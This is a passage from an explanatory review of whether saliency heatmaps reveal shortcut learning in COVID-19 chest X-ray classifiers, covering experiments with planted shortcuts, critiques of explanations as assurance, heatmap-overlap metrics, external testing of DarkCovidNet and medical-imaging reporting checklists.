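The maps highlighted the tag or the stripes when a network relied on them. But the maps of normal networks also highlighted the tag, often nearly as much. On the dog photographs, the gradient maps of normal networks were closer to the ideal than those of networks with the shortcut. Guided backpropagation scored highest for finding the tag, but it also produced the most convincing false alarms. Clark and colleagues' results suggest that maps highlight the tag in normal networks because it is conspicuous and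 has sharp edges.

The next test covered a user who doesn't know about the tag and sees only images without it. The researchers compared the maps that networks relying on the tag produced for these images with those from normal networks. On the hand X-rays, the similarity was 0.75 for guided backpropagation, so a user would probably not have noticed a difference. For the other three methods, it was 0.35 to 0.39.

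Adebayo and colleagues concluded that none of the methods reliably warned of an unknown shortcut. The three lower figures support this less clearly, because the maps were only weakly similar on the researchers' own scale. But a user with one network has no normal network to compare it with, so they would have to recognise the problem from the map alone, and the map cannot highlight a tag in an image that has none.

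All four methods performed poorly on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew the blur was there. Blur is more like the differences in contrast and compression between COVID-19 image collections than a tag is.

The researchers also tested two explanation methods that don't use heatmaps. TCAV measures how strongly a network's output depends on a concept the user defines in advance, such as "has a hospital tag". It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them by name, and it gave fewer false alarms than the heatmaps, but it missed the blur. When they tested only ordinary medical concepts, the results for networks with and without the shortcut were too similar to tell apart. The other method ranks training images by how much they influenced a decision. For networks with a shortcut, more of the top-ranked images carried the planted signal, but a user would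 have to know which signal to look for.

Finally, 200 people rated whether they would recommend using a dog breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine learning model. The researchers warned one group about possible shortcuts but not the other. The median ratings were as follows.

| Explanation shown | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Shortcut network, no warning | Shortcut network, warning |
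|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no group rejected the faulty network. Heatmaps lowered its rating from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale, so they made people more hesitant without convincing them that anything was wrong. Even with a warning, only the people who saw TCAV results rated it below the middle. The participants were looking at images of dogs, and radiologists looking at X-rays might do better or worse.

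Adebayo and colleagues concluded that explanations can help confirm a shortcut if the shortcut is visible and the user already suspects it. They advised drawing the map for an image that contains the suspected signal, and for the class the signal predicts. Wang and colleagues had not done this for the negative class in their audit of COVID-Net, since they printed only maps of infected patients.

### The case against explanations as assurance

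Marzyeh Ghassemi, a computer scientist who studies machine learning in health care, had argued by 2020 that explanations might make doctors trust a system too much. In a talk reported in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi said that experts rated advice they believed came from a machine as less reliable than advice from a human, but that it influenced their decisions just as much. Ghassemi also cited a study in which people were less likely to catch a model's obvious errors when they could see how it weighed its inputs. That model was a simple formula, not an image classifier, but the finding casts doubt on the idea that showing people more of a model's workings helps them check it.

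In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argued against relying on explanations for individual patients. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) summarise the argument in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*. Explanations can be useful for studying how a model behaves in general, but users often cannot tell whether an explanation for a single patient makes sense and have to fall back on intuition.

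A doctor who sees a red patch over an area of haze will naturally assume that the network responded to the haze, although the map shows only the location. A 2026 review, *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, similarly warns that heatmaps rarely separate the cause of a prediction from features that merely accompany it, and that clinicians may place unwarranted trust in a map because it matches what they expect.

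Cinà and colleagues defend explanations in general but largely accept this criticism for images. They write that a single pixel has no meaning by itself, so when a map highlights a kidney, nobody can be sure the network recognised a kidney. Their main counterexample comes from patient records. If an explanation singles out a patient's blood glucose, a doctor knows what that is and can judge whether it should matter.

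Cinà and colleagues also argue that explanations can save time and money, because developers could use them to discard a medically implausible model before starting a slow and expensive clinical trial. On this view heatmaps supplement thorough testing, and they say that explanations should not replace it. Ghassemi took a fairly similar position in the talk, recommending the use of explanations to audit models for flaws and biases.

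The COVID-19 experiments support using heatmaps to look for shortcuts, since heatmaps gave Teixeira and colleagues a reason to doubt the networks with the best scores. External testing can also expose a faulty network, but it requires suitable images from another hospital, and a drop in accuracy alone does not reveal the cause. Heatmaps require no new patients and can suggest where to look for the cause. *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare*, a 2023 review of AI for heart recordings, describes saliency maps as "best suited to identifying incorrect foci" rather than truly explaining a model.

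### Alarms and clean maps

Adebayo's and Clark's groups found that heatmaps can raise false alarms, which complicates this defence. In the earlier invented example of 100 networks, 40% of those with shortcuts had maps centred outside the lungs, compared with 10% of the sound ones, so a network with a shortcut was four times as likely to have a misplaced map. If 30% of the sound networks also had misplaced maps, it would be only 1.3 times as likely, and a reader who began with a 50% estimate of a shortcut should raise it only to 57% after seeing one. Some of the maps that Dhont and colleagues drew for BIMCV may have been false alarms.

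A heatmap that highlights a marker is still useful as a warning if developers test it. They can erase the marker, or swap it between images as the Allen School researchers did. If the scores change, the network responds to the marker, even if the heatmap was unfaithful.

Developers can also dismiss a heatmap that suggests a shortcut. *Computer-aided diagnostic for classifying chest X-ray images using deep ensemble learning* (2022) prints Grad-CAM maps of two patients with pneumonia, and one map is partly bright outside the lungs. The authors report finding only a few such images when they checked, and conclude that marks outside the lungs are "not decisive factors". They could have tested this by erasing the marks and running the network again. They had drawn the maps to rule out the possibility that the network had learned artefacts in the lungs, but a network that relied on such an artefact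 would also produce maps centred on the lungs.

A clean map gives developers nothing comparable to test. It may come from a sound network, an unfaithful method or a careful choice of examples. A clean map is least able to rule out shortcuts that are spread across the whole image or hidden within the lungs, such as blur, contrast and signs of age or sex. To look for these, developers need matched test sets like the ones Badgeley and colleagues built for hip fractures.

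## 2022 to 2026: heatmaps in later papers and reporting rules

Researchers have continued to publish COVID-19 classifiers with lung-centred heatmaps. Earlier papers usually printed a few examples. In several recent ones, a doctor rates a larger set, or the researchers calculate how much of each heatmap lies over the lungs. Researchers still rarely test the trained network at another hospital.

### What authors conclude from their heatmaps

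Yang, Bennett and Duncan (2023), in *Robust and Interpretable COVID-19 Diagnosis on Chest X-ray Images using Adversarial Training*, trained 21 networks on COVID-QU-Ex, a dataset of 33,920 X-rays merged from ten repositories. The best network classified 97.0% of test images correctly as COVID-19, other pneumonia or normal. The researchers then tried to fool it by changing every pixel by 0.02, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the direction that raises the network's loss. People can hardly see the change, but the network's accuracy fell to 64.6%. When they trained the same design on images altered this way, a method called adversarial training, its accuracy was 95.0% on altered images and 96.2% on ordinary ones.

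Adversarial training also moved the Grad-CAM maps further onto the lungs and the areas that radiologists had marked as infected. Yang and colleagues therefore expected the maps to be generally "faithful to the models' decision-making process", although agreement with radiologists is evidence only that the maps are plausible. On one X-ray with text in the corner, the adversarially trained network's map highlighted the lungs but still highlighted the text. The researchers counted this as an improvement, but they report no test of how much the text still influenced the network.

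The closer comparisons used VGG19, because its maps matched the radiologists' marks better than those of more accurate networks did. All the maps came from COVID-19 images that the networks had classified correctly.

According to Yang and colleagues, the dataset's creators split the images so that no repository supplied both training and test images, which would make the test external. But the test set contains 20.0% of the images in each of the three classes, and a split that kept each of the ten repositories whole would be unlikely to produce the same percentage in every class.

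In *Explainable Deep Learning for Thoracic Radiographic Diagnosis*, Nicholas-Omoregbe, Shobayo and colleagues (2026) used the COVID-19 Radiography Database. Their network classified 95.3% of 3,175 test images correctly, but labelling every image "not COVID-19" would have scored 82.9%. The network missed 88 of the 542 COVID-19 images. They concluded from Grad-CAM that lung regions, not background artefacts, mainly drove the predictions. However, they had blacked out everything outside the lungs before training, so, as with Ho and colleagues' masked CT scans, there was little else for the maps to highlight.

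Shortcuts inside the lungs remain possible. An early version of this database took its normal and viral pneumonia images from Kermany's collection of young children's X-rays, and the current version does not list patients' ages. Nicholas-Omoregbe and colleagues left external testing to future work.

In *ARTEMIS*, Sahin, Ulutas and colleagues (2026) tested one network design on five datasets of X-rays or CT scans. Accuracy ranged from 90.1% to 99.4%, which they described as strong generalisation. But they trained the design separately on each dataset and tested it on held-out images from the same dataset. These internal tests show that the design can learn each dataset, but not that a network trained on one works on another. Two of the X-ray datasets had the same three classes, so the researchers could have trained on one and tested on the other, after checking for duplicates.

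The 99.4% came from a new set of 18,000 CT slices, mostly or entirely from a hospital in Yozgat, Turkey. The description suggests the slices showing community-acquired pneumonia came from another dataset. If so, a network could have recognised that class by its source.

In *COVIXNet*, Zerrouki and Azzaz-Rahmani (2026) used 8,591 X-rays from several sources. They report that radiologists rated 92% of the network's heatmaps as relevant, and they call the network a promising tool for hospitals.

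| Paper | Accuracy | Conclusion drawn from heatmaps | Test on outside images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 97.0% | Adversarially trained networks give meaningful and faithful maps | Described as repository-independent, but doubtful |
| Nicholas-Omoregbe and colleagues | 95.3% | The network relies on the lungs, not on artefacts | None |
| Sahin and colleagues | 90.1–99.4% | Decisions rest on signs of disease, not on artefacts | None |
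| Zerrouki and Azzaz-Rahmani | 96.8% | The maps are clinically meaningful | None mentioned in the abstract |

### Counting good heatmaps

A review of many maps is better evidence than a few printed examples, but its value depends on which maps the reviewers see and what counts as a good one. *PulmoX-Net* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives unusually detailed results from such a review. Its network sorts chest X-rays into nine broad patterns, such as "inflammatory processes" and "chest wall changes". None is COVID-19, but the review would work the same way for a COVID-19 network.

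Clinicians reviewed Grad-CAM maps for 100 correctly classified images. They judged that 93 maps focused at least partly on the lungs or thorax, 95 at least partly matched where they expected an abnormality, and 9 highlighted artefacts. If the 100 maps were a random sample, the share highlighting artefacts among all correctly classified images could be about 5% to 16%.

The network misclassified about 145 of its 1,347 test images, and the clinicians reviewed none of these. A network that relies on a marker is right when the marker matches the patient's disease status and often wrong when it doesn't. This shortcut is therefore easiest to notice in the network's mistakes, for example when it confidently diagnoses disease in a patient with clear lungs and a marker in the corner of the image.

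Heatmaps highlighted artefacts in 9% of correct answers, and in those cases the network may have been right for the wrong reason. The rate among errors would help show whether artefacts also led to mistakes. If it were also 9%, artefacts would probably not explain many of them, but a rate of 40% would be good reason to suspect that they did.

The standard for a good map was also low, since partial focus on the thorax was enough and the thorax fills most of a chest X-ray. At least two maps must have matched the expected site of the abnormality without focusing even partly on the lungs or thorax, which is odd because the diseases were all chest diseases. Wu and colleagues call the heatmaps qualitative aids and say that the network needs external validation before clinical use.

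For ARTEMIS, a radiologist reviewed a random sample of maps from each dataset. The maps were made with Grad-CAM++, a variant meant to work better when disease appears in several places. Random sampling is an improvement, but the paper does not give the number of maps, and the radiologist was one of its authors. The paper reports that the maps were appropriate in "over 95%" of high-confidence predictions in one passage and "more than 99%" in another. Counting only high-confidence predictions leaves out many of the cases where a network is most likely to be wrong, and a network that relies heavily on a shortcut may be confident in nearly all its predictions.

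The radiologist also accepted maps of normal scans that showed little or only scattered background highlighting, so almost any map of a normal scan could pass. But in a confounded dataset, a network may do well by recognising where the normal scans came from.

### Measuring overlap with the lungs

Other researchers evaluated heatmaps with a calculation instead of a doctor's opinion. Zerrouki and Azzaz-Rahmani report a score of 81.5% on the Pointing Game, which is the share of maps whose brightest point falls inside a marked region. A larger region makes a high score easier to reach. Randomly chosen points would score 10% if the region covered 10% of the image, but might score 40% if it covered both lungs.

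Nicholas-Omoregbe and colleagues defined a coverage ratio. It adds up the heatmap's values inside the lungs and divides by the total for the whole image:

coverage = Σ H(x, y) M(x, y) / Σ H(x, y)

H is the heatmap, and M is a lung mask equal to 1 inside the lungs and 0 elsewhere. No average coverage is reported for the test set.

Saeed and Rashid, in *Beyond Black-Box AI* (2026), applied a cut-off to each Grad-CAM map to get a plain highlighted area, then compared that area with lung outlines drawn by radiologists. They used two standard measures of overlap. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area shared by the highlight and the lungs, divided by the total area they cover together. The Dice score is twice the shared area, divided by the sum of the highlighted and lung areas. Both run from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. The study's six networks had accuracies between 90% and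 96%.

These measures can give conflicting results. For example, suppose an X-ray is a grid of 100 cells, 40 of which are lung, and all highlighted cells are equally bright.

| Heatmap | Highlighted cells | Of these, in the lungs | Coverage | IoU | Dice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly covers a small lesion | 10 | 10 | 100% | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Covers the lungs and much around them | 60 | 40 | 67% | 0.67 | 0.80 |
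| Exactly covers the lungs, for a network that responds to contrast | 40 | 40 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The most precise map scores lowest on IoU and Dice, because a small lesion fills little of the lungs. Coverage avoids that problem, but the network that uses a shortcut gets a perfect score on all three measures, because they depend only on where the highlight is. Even a measure of overlap with the disease itself could not rule out that a network relied on an arrow or a tube beside the disease.

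The lung mask can also distort the result. Nicholas-Omoregbe and colleagues calculated coverage with a simple program that treats the two largest dark areas of an X-ray as the lungs. Consolidation is pale, so the program may leave out the areas that a sound network should use. If the dark areas fill less than 5% or more than 80% of the image, the program counts the whole image as lung, which automatically makes coverage 100%.

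### DarkCovidNet at other hospitals

Haynes, Johnston and Elyan (2024), in *Generalisation challenges in deep learning models for medical imagery*, covered the lungs in images shown to networks they had already trained, instead of using heatmaps. This shows what a particular network uses more directly than the earlier method of Maguolo and Nanni, and of Sadre and colleagues, who trained new networks on images without lungs to show what information is available in a dataset.

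The training data were typical of 2020. All 184 COVID-19 images came from Cohen's collection, and all 5,000 other images came from CheXpert, which was collected at a hospital in California before the pandemic. The researchers trained six networks:

- DarkCovidNet and Deep-COVID, two published designs
- three copies of a standard network, DenseNet-121, with different earlier training
- a simple network with four convolutional layers.

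The first DenseNet was pretrained only on ImageNet photographs. The second was also pretrained to distinguish pneumonia from normal lungs in NIH X-rays. The third was pretrained on NIH X-rays and then on a private collection with more than 3,000 COVID-19 images.

The researchers tested the networks on three outside datasets. The first combined newer images from Cohen's collection with Brazilian X-rays. The researchers considered it a weak test because some of its images might share a source with the training data. The second came from hospitals in Spain and four other countries. The third had 426 infected and 426 uninfected patients from one hospital in Granada over the same period. The last two columns below show results for held-out images with a black box over a random area or over the lungs. All figures are AUCs averaged over three training runs.

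| Network | Held-out images | Cohen and Brazil | Five countries | Granada | Random area hidden | Lungs hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DarkCovidNet | 1.000 | 0.553 | 0.552 | 0.510 | 0.999 | 0.842 |
| Deep-COVID | 0.989 | 0.652 | 0.677 | 0.609 | 0.982 | 0.910 |
| DenseNet, photographs | 0.946 | 0.718 | 0.569 | 0.571 | 0.917 | 0.877 |
| DenseNet, NIH X-rays | 0.629 | 0.672 | 0.764 | 0.743 | 0.597 | 0.453 |
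| DenseNet, NIH and COVID-19 X-rays | 0.881 | 0.782 | 0.825 | 0.772 | 0.864 | 0.614 |
| Four-layer network | 0.840 | 0.612 | 0.547 | 0.505 | 0.781 | 0.761 |

DarkCovidNet separated the held-out images perfectly but did little better than guessing on the images from Granada. It still had an AUC of 0.842 on images with the lungs hidden. As in the Leeds study, the model tested was a new copy of Ozturk and colleagues' design, trained on different images than the original.

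The DenseNet trained on photographs lost only 0.04 when the box moved from a random area to the lungs. Haynes and colleagues took this to mean that it relied almost entirely on features outside the lungs. That conclusion is a little too strong, because a network that has learned both a disease and a shortcut may do well with either one hidden. But the DenseNet's AUC of about 0.57 on two of the outside datasets suggests that it had learned little about the disease.

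DarkCovidNet's performance fell more than Deep-COVID's when a box hid the lungs, yet it did worse on all three outside datasets. Evidently, the box covered some features that DarkCovidNet used but that did not help on those datasets. These may have included a shortcut within the lung area, such as a difference in sharpness, since the CheXpert images were at most 500 pixels on a side while the COVID-19 images ranged up to 3,500. The box may also have covered some text markers. Haynes and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot detect shortcuts inside the lungs.

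A developer who compared only the held-out results would have chosen DarkCovidNet over the DenseNet trained on NIH X-rays, even though the DenseNet did much better on the Granada images. The DenseNet may have been detecting pneumonia in general, since it was first trained to do that. Its AUC fell below 0.5 when the lungs were hidden, as one would hope. Haynes and colleagues recommend hiding the lungs as a check when no outside images are available. They write that saliency maps can reveal reliance on inappropriate features but must not replace external validation.

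### What the reporting rules ask

CLAIM, the checklist that the Cambridge reviewers used to exclude poorly documented papers, was updated in 2024 and now has 44 items instead of 42. The original already included an item for authors to report how they had validated any explanation methods they used. Tejani and Klontzas (2024), summarizing the update in *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*, explain that it discourages the word "validation" because it is "ambiguous". The recommended terms are "internal testing" for held-out images and "external testing" for a completely separate dataset, such as one from another institution.

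Zerrouki and Azzaz-Rahmani claim "validated explainability", and Sahin and colleagues say that a radiologist validated their heatmaps. In both cases, experts judged how the maps looked. Neither claim means that the network worked on outside patients, or that anyone tested whether the maps were faithful.

Several CLAIM items would help a reader spot confounding. *Performance of Commercial Deep Learning-Based Radiation Dose Optimization Software in Pediatric Radiology*, a review that applied the 2024 version, lists "data sources", "image acquisition protocol" and "disjoint partition level" among them. The last covers the level at which training and test data are separated, such as image, patient or hospital. The image acquisition item is new, and reporting it could reveal that infected patients had portable X-rays while the others did not.

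TRIPOD+AI, also from 2024, is a 27-item checklist for studies that develop or evaluate clinical prediction models of any kind. It calls for separate descriptions of the data sources used for development and evaluation. For COVID-19 classifiers, readers also need to know which sources supplied the images for each diagnosis. A paper could state that its training and test images both came from Cohen's collection and the NIH without making clear that all the infected patients came from Cohen's collection and all the others from the NIH.

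Both checklists concern reporting, so a paper that uses a badly confounded dataset can comply by describing it in full. PROBAST+AI, the 2025 update of the tool that the systematic reviewers used, is used to assess study design. It has separate parts for model development and evaluation, and its first domain now covers data sources as well as participants. Reviewers can therefore mark down a study for combining sources in this way, even if its heatmaps look good.

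Studies can also score well on a reporting checklist without testing their models on outside data. *Artificial Intelligence for Radiographic Diagnosis of Peri-Implantitis* (2026) used CLAIM to assess studies of dental X-rays and found that they met 73.3% of the items on average. The highest-scoring study met 33 of 40. None of the studies had tested its model on outside data, and only one reported an explanation method.

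Readers also cannot assume that authors have followed a checklist they mention. The European Society of Radiology's *Self-reporting with checklists in AI research on medical imaging* summarises a review of 118 papers that referred to the CLAIM checklist. Only 12 supplied a completed checklist, while 70 mentioned following CLAIM but provided no proof. The reviewers compared the completed checklists with the papers and found that an average of 81% of the claims were valid.

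### Questions for a paper with heatmaps

Readers can often tell whether source and label can be separated by using the methods section to list how many infected and uninfected patients each source supplied. If every source supplied only one group, neither a high internal score nor a lung-centred heatmap can establish whether the model detects disease or recognises the source. Even when one hospital supplied both groups, it is worth checking whether they differed in age, date, X-ray machine or view.

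A test of the network at outside hospitals should include infected and uninfected patients from the same hospitals, as in Granada. The test should use the network as already trained, because retraining it at each hospital, as Sahin and colleagues did with each dataset, could let it learn new shortcuts.

Authors can test a heatmap by altering the region it highlights. If it highlights a text marker, they can swap the marker between X-rays, as the Allen School researchers did. If it highlights an area of haze, they can cover the haze and, as a control, an equally large area elsewhere. A much larger fall in the network's score when the haze is covered is evidence that the network uses something in that area. It could still be an arrow or a tube, so the authors need to look at what they covered.

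Authors should report how many heatmaps they drew, how they selected the ones they reviewed, and whether they chose the heatmap method beforehand, since developers can almost always find three good maps among twenty. The sample should include uninfected patients, with maps for the diagnosis the network gave them. Reviewers are less likely to approve a map out of habit if they don't know which network produced it or whether that network's diagnosis was right.

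**Does the sample include errors?** Missed cases and false alarms are more useful when a paper reports them separately, with the number of each. If a network makes few mistakes, someone can review them all.
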